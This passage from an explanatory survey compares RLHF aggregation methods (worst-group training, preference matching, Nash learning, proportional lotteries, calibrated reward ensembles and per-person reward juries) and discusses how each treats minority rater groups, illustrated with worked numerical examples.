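| Shortfall from each group's favorite answer | 44% |
| Gain over the starting model | 50% |

In the last row, training changes nothing, because anything that helps one group makes the other worse off than before. Measuring the shortfall gives more weight to the group with more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, leaving out the aid information makes low-income users worse off by 1 unit, while including it makes high-income users worse off by 0.1, so the model would include it about 91% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues measure a similar shortfall in their theorem about pooled training, but their max-min objective doesn't use it.

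### Comparing prediction errors instead of rewards

Another way to avoid the zero point is never to compare rewards between groups at all. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to the DPO loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. Constants added to a group's rewards drop out of this loss.

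The algorithm gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$. When it draws a comparison from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from the group, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the language model with a step proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. Dividing by $N_g$ compensates for drawing comparisons from small groups less often. For a group with 2% of the data, $N/N_g$ is 50, so a few careless choices by its raters can have a large effect.

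The worst-group objective treats the group with the highest loss as the worst served. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, and some choices are unpredictable. If the members of one group choose at random, its loss can't fall below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Suppose a minority chooses its favorite answer 90% of the time. A model that predicts the minority's choices no better than a coin flip has a loss of 0.69 for that group too, although it could reduce that loss to 0.33. That improvement wouldn't lower the worst-group objective, because the random group's loss would still be 0.69.

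Ramesh and colleagues also put the rater's group in the prompt. The model can then give X to one group and Y to the other, so in principle neither group has to compromise. This is closer to personalization than to choosing one answer for everyone, and it requires the developer to know each user's group when the model is in use.

Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups to separate the effect of a group's size from that of how hard its preferences are to learn. Giving more weight to comparisons from the smaller group worked almost as well as their method when the groups differed only in size. Weighting by size had no effect when the groups were equal in size but had different preferences, while their method still reduced the worst group's loss.

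They then tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst-group version improved loss and accuracy for the country the model predicted worst, and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries that needed the most extra weight were not the ones with the least data. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these two were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five.

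The experiment treated each country as unanimous, though, because each training comparison set the country's most popular answer against another option chosen at random. An Egyptian who gave a less popular answer had no influence on the result, so the method protected Egypt as a whole but not the minorities within it.

### Why finding groups takes repeated choices

If the developer doesn't know the groups, the EM procedure has to infer them, and one comparison per rater isn't enough for that. Suppose 100 identical raters each compare A and B once, and each has a 70% chance of choosing A. Two reward models can explain these data very well if one is fitted to the roughly 70 raters who chose A and the other to the roughly 30 who chose B. The procedure would then split the raters into two groups because of chance differences in their choices, even though they all have the same preferences.

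Shirali and colleagues also show that the reverse mistake is possible, because opposing camps can produce the same comparisons as indifferent raters. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues found in their work on DPO that two-way comparisons alone may not separate the groups, and they recommend richer feedback, such as three-way choices.

Even with repeated choices, a small group is much harder to find than a large one. For example, a pool of 1,000 raters might include 20 from a minority. On pairs where the groups disagree, each rater chooses their own group's favorite 80% of the time. In this example, the procedure already has the right reward model for each group and only needs to assign the raters.

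| Disputed comparisons per rater | Minority raters assigned correctly | Majority raters assigned to the minority by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 196 |
| 5 | 19 | 57 |
| 15 | 20 | 4 |

With five comparisons per rater, the procedure assigns nearly all of the minority correctly, but three-quarters of the raters it places in the minority group belong to the majority. Refitting the minority's reward model on that group's choices would then pull it toward the majority's preferences. The assignment rule could allow for how rare the minority is, but it would then assign more minority raters to the majority. Only comparisons on which the groups disagree help to tell them apart, so if they disagree on just one pair in ten, each rater must make about 150 comparisons to provide 15 useful ones.

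A developer who can collect only 10,000 comparisons therefore has to choose between more raters and more comparisons from each. With 10,000 raters, the data would include about 200 minority raters, but the developer couldn't identify them from a single choice each. With 100 raters making 100 choices each, the developer could identify the minority raters easily, but there would be only two on average, and a 13% chance of none. A pool of 1,000 raters is a compromise, but the table suggests that ten comparisons each may not be enough to identify minority raters if few of those comparisons concern a disputed matter.

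### What a group with 200 comparisons can teach a reward model

In all three of those pools, a group that makes up 2% of the raters supplies about 200 of the 10,000 comparisons. Although this small share no longer limits the group's weight in the objective, it still limits how accurately the developer can learn what the group prefers. A reward model has to learn much more than a single win rate, but even for one win rate near 50%, 200 comparisons give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for all 10,000.

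Max-min training makes these errors more harmful. If the smallest group is also the worst served, the language model learns to score well on the reward model that had the least data, and it can do so by exploiting that model's mistakes instead of giving answers the group likes.

With this kind of training, a larger pool directly helps a minority. If the pool grows from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 in the same proportions, the group's comparisons increase from about 200 to about 2,000. The random error in its reward model then falls by a factor of about three, and the objective gives the group its full weight. In a pooled reward model, the same increase would not change the fitted ranking.

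Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served the two groups about equally well only once the minority share reached about 20%. They propose letting groups learn from each other's data. The majority and minority may disagree about tone but both dislike wrong answers, and separate reward models would each have to learn this from one group's data alone.

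Their method represents a text by $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ and gives group $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),\,Bw_u\rangle$$

All groups share the matrix $B$, which describes $K$ traits, such as brevity or correctness. The weights $w_u$ measure how much each trait matters to group $u$. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows each rater's group. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, so that the language model is rewarded less for answers unlike those that raters have compared.

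When each group has its own reward model, the bound on the error for group $u$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. Their Lemma 3.3 replaces this with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons from all groups. For a group with 2% of the data, that would cut this part of the bound by a factor of about seven.

The lemma as stated is too strong. If the majority supplies unlimited data and the minority makes only one comparison, the bound implies that the error for the minority approaches zero, but the developer can't learn from the majority's choices how much the minority cares about each trait. Sharing traits does reduce how much the developer has to learn from the minority's data. With two shared traits whose weights add up to one, the developer has to learn only one number, instead of the $d$ numbers needed without sharing ($d$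 is 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2).

Their Theorem 4.2 gives the number of comparisons that is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible max-min result. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$N\sim\max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\;\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^4}\right\}$$

The first term is the usual one for learning rewards. The second is added by the need to identify the worst-served group, where $\Delta_{\min}$ measures how clearly that group stands out. Halving $\Delta_{\min}$ multiplies the data required by 16.

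Mukherjee and colleagues define $\Delta_{\min}$ using the entropy that a model would have if it were tuned for each group alone. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over answers. They claim in Lemma 4.1 that the worst-served group is the one whose own model has the highest entropy. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst served without changing any model's entropy. In the original X and Y example, with $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the minority is worst served, yet the majority's model has the higher entropy. The lemma can therefore hold only for some choices of where zero sits on each group's reward scale, and the second term of the bound depends on the lemma. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that earlier work shifts the rewards by a fixed reference, but they leave this out to keep the presentation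 simple.

The experiments don't depend on these proofs. In the new version of the movie-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared 70% about positive tone and 30% about brevity. In a second test, on grade-school math problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step Socratic explanations. The table gives the average score of the tuned model's answers by the minority's standard.

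| Minority share | Reviews: separate rewards | Reviews: shared traits | Math: separate rewards | Math: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math when it used the true rewards instead of learned ones. On reviews, the minority's score fell as its share shrank under both methods, even though the objective doesn't depend on shares. Sharing traits reduced this decline and also helped the majority, which scored 0.693 with shared traits and 0.445 with separate rewards when the minority's share was 1%.

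The math results are less consistent. Separate rewards did better for the minority once it supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough comparisons of its own and the shared traits became a constraint. But the minority's score under separate rewards was higher with 1% of the data than with 5%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

A third test, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, shows that the worst-served group is not always the minority. The majority wanted answers that were both helpful and harmless, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. At a 1% minority share, sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The result was worse by the max-min standard, which is based only on the lower of the two scores, though Mukherjee and colleagues present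 the minority's gain as a success.

### Tiny groups, hostile groups and losses to the majority

The most common worry about max-min training is that it gives a handful of people as much weight as everyone else combined. In a pool of 1,000, 20 raters who coordinate their choices could form a group and count as much as the other 980. A developer can require a minimum group size, but then has to decide how small a minority can be before it loses protection.

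A group may also want something that no developer should provide. One of the groups in the Tulu2-7B test asked for answers "in an unfriendly manner", and max-min training gave it more of what it wanted. Rudeness is fairly harmless, but max-min training could also favor the 5% of users in the earlier example, who gain 3 units from answers that demean a religious group while everyone else loses 0.1. If a civil answer counts as zero for everybody, max-min training picks the civil answer, because the demeaning one leaves most people at −0.1. But if the 5% value the demeaning answer at 0 and the civil one at −3, max-min training picks the demeaning answer, even though their preference is the same and only the zero point has moved.

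Measuring each group's shortfall from its favorite answer doesn't solve this. The model would demean people about 97% of the time and include the Pell Grant information 91% of the time, in both cases because a few people have much more at stake than the many who disagree with them. The developer can't tell from the rewards alone whether someone needs financial aid or enjoys an insult, and so has to decide which claims deserve protection before training starts.

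The data also don't determine how many groups to use. Chakraborty and colleagues used two, in experiments they had built with two groups. With too few reward models, a small group may be absorbed into a larger one, and max-min training can't protect a group that has no reward model. A developer can try several numbers and keep the one whose reward models best predict new choices. But if an extra reward model raises accuracy from 40% to 70% for a group with 2% of the comparisons, overall accuracy improves by only 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

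Aouad and colleagues avoid mixtures of hidden groups because they consider them often impossible to identify. Their estimator fits one set of rewards by minimizing the number of comparisons the rewards get wrong, instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. On simulated people based on real survey respondents, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. They prove that the estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if individual deviations from the average are symmetric. The deviations in the Pell Grant example are not symmetric, and this estimator, too, leaves out the aid information when most comparisons go against it.

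The last objection is that the max-min rule, taken literally, would impose a large loss on 98% of users for a tiny gain to the other 2%, as long as the 2% remained worse off. The published tests show little sign of this. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, max-min training served the first group in each pair at least about as well as pooled training did. But those groups disagreed mostly about style, and a model can often be made clearer or friendlier for one group without becoming much worse for another.

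Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too conservative and offer a parameter that trades worst-case performance against average performance, but they leave the choice of its value to future work. For illustration, suppose a developer gives weight $\lambda$ to the worst-served group's reward and $1-\lambda$ to the average reward over all users. Because the average depends on the minority's size, so does the value of $\lambda$ above which Y wins. With the original rewards for X and Y, that value is 43% for a minority of 2% and 31% for a minority of 20%.

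## Methods that give each group influence in proportion to its share

Max-min training ignores a group's size, while pooled training may leave a small group with no visible effect. As a middle option, a developer could give each group influence in proportion to its size, so that an answer preferred by 40% of raters comes up about 40% of the time. When there are only two answers, a pooled reward model often contains the information needed to do this. The proportions usually disappear later, when the developer tunes the language model.

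### How a narrow lead becomes near-total control

Suppose a share $s$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the pooled reward model has learned this split exactly. Putting its rewards into the formula for the tuned model gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. A small coefficient raises the raters' odds to a high power. The table shows how often the tuned model gives A if the starting model gives the two answers equally often.

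| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a 60–40 split, lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.1 cuts B from 40% of answers to about 2%, even with the same raters and reward model. Developers choose the coefficient mainly to guard against flaws in the reward model, but it also determines how often the model gives the answer the minority prefers.

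A coefficient of 1 preserves the raters' split only if the starting model gives A and B equally often. If it gives B 90% of the time, the tuned model gives A 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even a perfect reward model would not remove this bias, because the bias comes from the starting model. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model almost never gives one of the answers because the starting model almost never did.

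They sampled pairs of answers from two language models and found that the starting model often favored one text almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. They suspect length is part of the reason, since each added word lowers a text's probability. But a model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, so strongly favoring one text over another doesn't necessarily mean it strongly favors the opinion that text expresses.

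### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ must be the same for every answer. The tuned model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. With two answers, this probability equals the Bradley-Terry win rate, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the output. This property is called preference matching. Provably, no other penalty of this kind achieves it, apart from adding terms that don't affect the solution.

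With more than two answers, preference matching produces each answer at the rate implied by the pooled reward model, which may differ from the share of raters who rank it first. In the refusal example, 60% of raters rank A first and the other 40% rank B first, but preference matching produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and the refusal 11%.

The method's bonus for variety also rewards nonsense, which makes up most possible strings of words. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive piece of text is under a model, and is low for fluent text. One small model, OPT-1.3B, reached a perplexity of about 2,300 under the pure version of the method, compared with about 7 under standard training. The team therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

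This version reduced the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long on average. The experiment compared the language model with a reward model, so it doesn't show that any group of people got its share.

Preference matching works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. A larger pool only makes the estimate of the split between raters more precise, and the method still can't distinguish a minority preference from a mistake. If a tenth of raters choose the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, a model that matched them exactly would give that answer a tenth of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, so someone has to decide which prompts those are.

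### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning drops the single score and works with the win rates themselves. It treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and raters pick the better answer. The developer looks for the model whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y,y')\big]$$

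Because both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time against every opponent. Without a KL penalty, this is the voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn analyzed in 1984. The rule can return a probability distribution over several answers instead of one winner.

The solution randomizes only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. A model that always gave one answer would lose to a rival that gave the answer most raters prefer to it. The solution gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. These probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities and aren't proportional to the sizes of the groups, so B, the favorite of 35% of raters, comes up less often than C, the favorite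 of 25%.

With two answers there can be no circle. If the model gives A with probability $p$ and its opponent gives A with probability $q$, the model wins with probability

$$\tfrac12+(p-q)\big(s-\tfrac12\big)$$

When $s$ exceeds one half, a higher $p$ is always better, so the solution gives A every time. A group with 49% of the raters never gets B, the response it prefers. A KL penalty would leave B some probability, but that probability would depend on the penalty's coefficient and the starting model as well as on the group's share.

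In the refusal example, A beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so Nash learning always produces A, even if more refusals are added. The minority loses the advantage it had under Borda count. Nash learning can still benefit average utility, since it has the best worst-case guarantee of the methods Gölz and colleagues compared.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether scoring the game differently could serve minorities better. They replaced the win rate $p$ with a function $\Psi(p)$. The game always picks the Condorcet winner, when one exists, if $\Psi(p) < \Psi(1/2)$ for every $p$ below one half and $\Psi(p) \geq \Psi(1/2)$ for every $p$ above it. This makes the method robust, because a model of raters' preferences only has to put each pair on the correct side of 50%, but it also means that a majority of 51% counts as much as one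 of 99%. They also prove that no smooth scoring rule learnable from comparisons can guarantee a unique solution that matches a chosen split.

As with pooled training on two answers, a larger pool only makes the majority's win more certain.

### Estimating groups' shares from win rates

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly require proportionality. They group raters by favorite answer, write $w_k$ for the share who rank answer $k$ first, and propose two axioms.

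The first, population-proportional alignment, requires that

$$\frac{\pi(k)}{w_k}\ge\alpha$$

for every group, where $\alpha$ is greater than zero and may depend on the population. At $\alpha=1$, every favorite comes up exactly as often as its share of supporters. At $\alpha=0.5$, each comes up at least half that often. The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Its favorite may come up with probability at most $\gamma_1 w_k+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to one. Only a group that includes everybody can then be sure of getting its way.

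Drawing a rater at random and giving that person's favorite satisfies both axioms perfectly. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. But it requires knowing people's favorites, which can't be determined from pairwise win rates. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. All three pairs split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 if half the population ranked B over A over C and the other half ranked C over A over B. B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second, so no method that uses only win rates can be exactly proportional in both.

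The example also puts an upper limit on $\alpha$. Any method must give at least one of the three answers a probability of a third or less. In some population with these same win rates, half the people rank that answer first, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $\tfrac13\div\tfrac12=\tfrac23$. For $M$ answers, the same reasoning shows that no method can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for all populations.

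Win rates do set a ceiling on each group's size. People whose favorite is A choose it in every comparison, so A's win rate against any rival is at least their share. The share is therefore no larger than A's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues call this ceiling $u_i$ and give each answer a probability proportional to it:

$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}p(i,j),\qquad \pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the refusal example, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for the refusal. The method gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is exactly proportional. In the 50–50 example, each answer's lowest win rate is 0.5, so the method gives each one a third of the time, which is the best that any method can guarantee. The value of $\alpha$ is always at least $1/\sum_j u_j$, so a developer can compute a guarantee from the data without knowing the groups.

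The limit on manipulation is loose in the worst case. A group with a share of $w_k$ can raise its favorite's probability to at most $(1+w_k)/2$, which is 52.5% for a group with a 5% share. A tighter bound, $u_k/(u_k+1-w_k)$, is often much lower. In the refusal example, it equals each group's true share, so neither group can gain by lying, whereas under Borda count a third of the majority could change the winner by lying. In the first of the 50–50 populations, A's supporters can falsely rank C above B, which removes B from the lottery and raises A's probability from a third to a half, their true share.

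The method has three weaknesses when applied to text. It assumes that raters make no errors, so it treats a 20% mistake rate like a 20% minority. Its results also change when an answer is reworded. If the answers include a second version of B that raters consider equally good, each version has a ceiling of 0.4, and B's side rises from 40% to 57% of the output. Preference matching would give the same 57%. Finally, the method counts only first choices, so it ignores how acceptable an answer is to everyone else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a classic criticism of Borda count, that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject. Proportional lotteries tend to do the opposite and can pass over a compromise that everybody ranks second.

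No method can satisfy both proportional alignment and the rule that a Condorcet winner must always win, because proportional alignment requires choosing every group's favorite some of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability toward the answers whose groups have the highest upper limits on their share. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Both pooled training and Nash learning chose movies that beat a random pick about 77% to 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite was never chosen. The fully proportional version of the new method beat a random pick only 60% of the time, with $\alpha$ at 0.49. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under pooled training, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a mildly relaxed version of the new method.

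The results for language models are weaker. The team tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on simulated preferences among ten colors. With the new method, $\alpha$ was 0.09, so the worst-served group's color came up at 9% of its fair rate, compared with zero for DPO. In a test on answers for readers with different levels of expertise, $\alpha$ was 0.14 for the new method and 0.13 for DPO. In a test on style, $\alpha$ was 0.50 for the new method and 0.38 for DPO. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers in these two tests, which adds noise.

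The method uses anonymous comparisons. A larger pool makes the win rates more accurate, which matters most for small groups, but it doesn't bring the ceilings on the groups' shares closer to the true shares.

### Matching the raters' split with several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a set of reward models instead of one. Each model $r_j$ has a weight $w_j$ and votes for the answer to which it gives the higher score. The set is pairwise calibrated if its weighted vote matches the raters' split on every pair:

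$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(a)>r_j(b)\big]=p(a,b)$$

In the refusal example, two reward models together match all three splits. One, with a weight of 0.6, ranks A first, B second and the refusal last. The other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks B first, the refusal second and A last. A developer can tune a separate language model to each reward model and pick one at random for each request, using these weights, so that users get A 60% of the time and B 40%. The developer can also show both models' answers side by side, combine them into one text, or let each user choose a model.

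The method needs no group labels or rater identities, but it doesn't recover the real groups. In the 50–50 example, a set that never ranks B first and a set that puts half its weight on rankings with B first are both perfectly calibrated. A minority's favorite answer may therefore never come up, even when the set's votes match the raters' on every pair. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show how often people rank an answer first among several, and suggest collecting rankings.

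Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known win rates, but approximate calibration takes few models. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly drawn raters, the average squared error on a pair would be at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 models would typically come within 10 percentage points of the true split. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared error allowed.

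But squared error barely rises when a small group is left out. Omitting a group with 2% of the raters adds only 0.0004 to the error on pairs where that group disagrees with everyone else, so a developer who adds models until the error stops falling may never add one for that group.

The team trained the models one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones, and then readjusted the weights. They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, which averaged between 3.5 and 10 raters per pair, although AI models supplied the scores in one dataset. Sets of two to four models matched the splits among raters better than any single reward model that casts one all-or-nothing vote per pair, and improvement slowed at about six models. This comparison is weak, because a standard reward model also predicts probabilities, which can reflect a split. The reward models in each set ranked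 new answers differently from one another, but the team didn't test whether a real minority preferred the resulting language models.

The training data must keep the raters' individual votes instead of merging them into majority labels. Using only a few raters per pair adds noise. If the population is evenly divided, four votes per pair add 0.0625 to the measured squared error, even for a perfect set. This amount is the same for every set, so it doesn't change which set is best. More raters mainly make the best set easier to find.

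### Voting with a reward model for each person

If the developer knows who made each comparison, it can learn individual preferences and then choose a voting rule openly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes such a system. It learns a small number of shared reward functions from many people's comparisons and represents each person by a list of weights on those functions. Adding someone later requires fitting only that person's weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. When a request arrives, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one.

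Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set by hand how much weight the jurors gave to values such as equality and respect for authority. Each jury of 30 had 10 jurors from each century. The table shows whose favorite won most often, and in what percentage of 200 randomly drawn juries.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
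| Gender equality | 16th century (55%) | 16th century (67%) | 20th century (66%) | 20th century (66%) |
| Marriage | 16th century (47%) | 16th century (41%) | 20th century (80%) | 20th century (70%) |

Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Both rules favored the 16th-century jurors, who agreed with each other most, while the other two favored the group in the middle. The 21st-century jurors made up a third of each jury, but no rule made their favorite the most frequent winner on either question.

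An explicit vote therefore isn't proportional by itself, because each of these rules picks one winner per request and the same group can lose every time. But individual reward models can estimate each person's favorite candidate, so a developer could use random dictatorship, which means drawing one juror at random for each request and returning that juror's favorite. In the refusal example, this would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%, and rewording B would not raise its share. Similarly, Freedman uses instant runoff as her main rule because near-copies of an answer don't change which answer wins.

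More raters help make the jury resemble the population. Freedman bounds how far the jury's values can be from the public's, and part of that bound is the error from sampling a limited number of jurors. With six shared reward functions, the rate she cites for random samples implies that halving this part takes more than 32 times as many jurors. The share of jurors who support a particular answer approaches the public's share much faster as jurors are added. Reducing errors in the individual reward models requires more comparisons from each person, not more jurors.

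### When one of the answers does harm

A proportional method may be fair over a million conversations, but each user sees only one randomly drawn response. This hardly matters for wedding toasts, where variety may even be welcome. In the Pell Grant example, if raters make no errors, a proportional model mentions the grant to one user in five. A low-income student who asks once has an 80% chance of not hearing about it and can't tell that asking again might produce a different answer. Average utility rises by only 0.024, a fifth of the gain if the model always mentioned the grant.

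Choosing answers at random in proportion to each group's share can also expose a minority to harm that majority rule would prevent. In the earlier example, 5% of users want answers that demean a religious group. Their small share would limit how often such answers appear, but the answers would still harm the people who read them. A model that matched this share exactly would produce 50,000 of them in a million relevant requests, while Nash learning would produce none.

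Halpern and colleagues say that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. But they warn that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that a seemingly neutral answer can be biased. As another safeguard, they propose removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and prove that this reduces calibration only slightly. However, this test measures only how often a model disagrees. Suppose 2% of raters differ from everyone else on a tenth of all pairs. A reward model that represents them disagrees with the population about 49 times as often as one that represents the majority. The ratio is the same whether the 2% want insults or information about financial aid.

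A developer could instead rule out harmful answers before the lottery and choose randomly among the rest. The developer can't use raters' shares to decide which answers are too harmful, because a 5% group affects the win rates in the same way whether or not its favorite answer harms other people. Where the minority needs information, one answer can often serve both groups. A single line about the Pell Grant in every reply would reach all the low-income students and give everyone else only one extra line to read.
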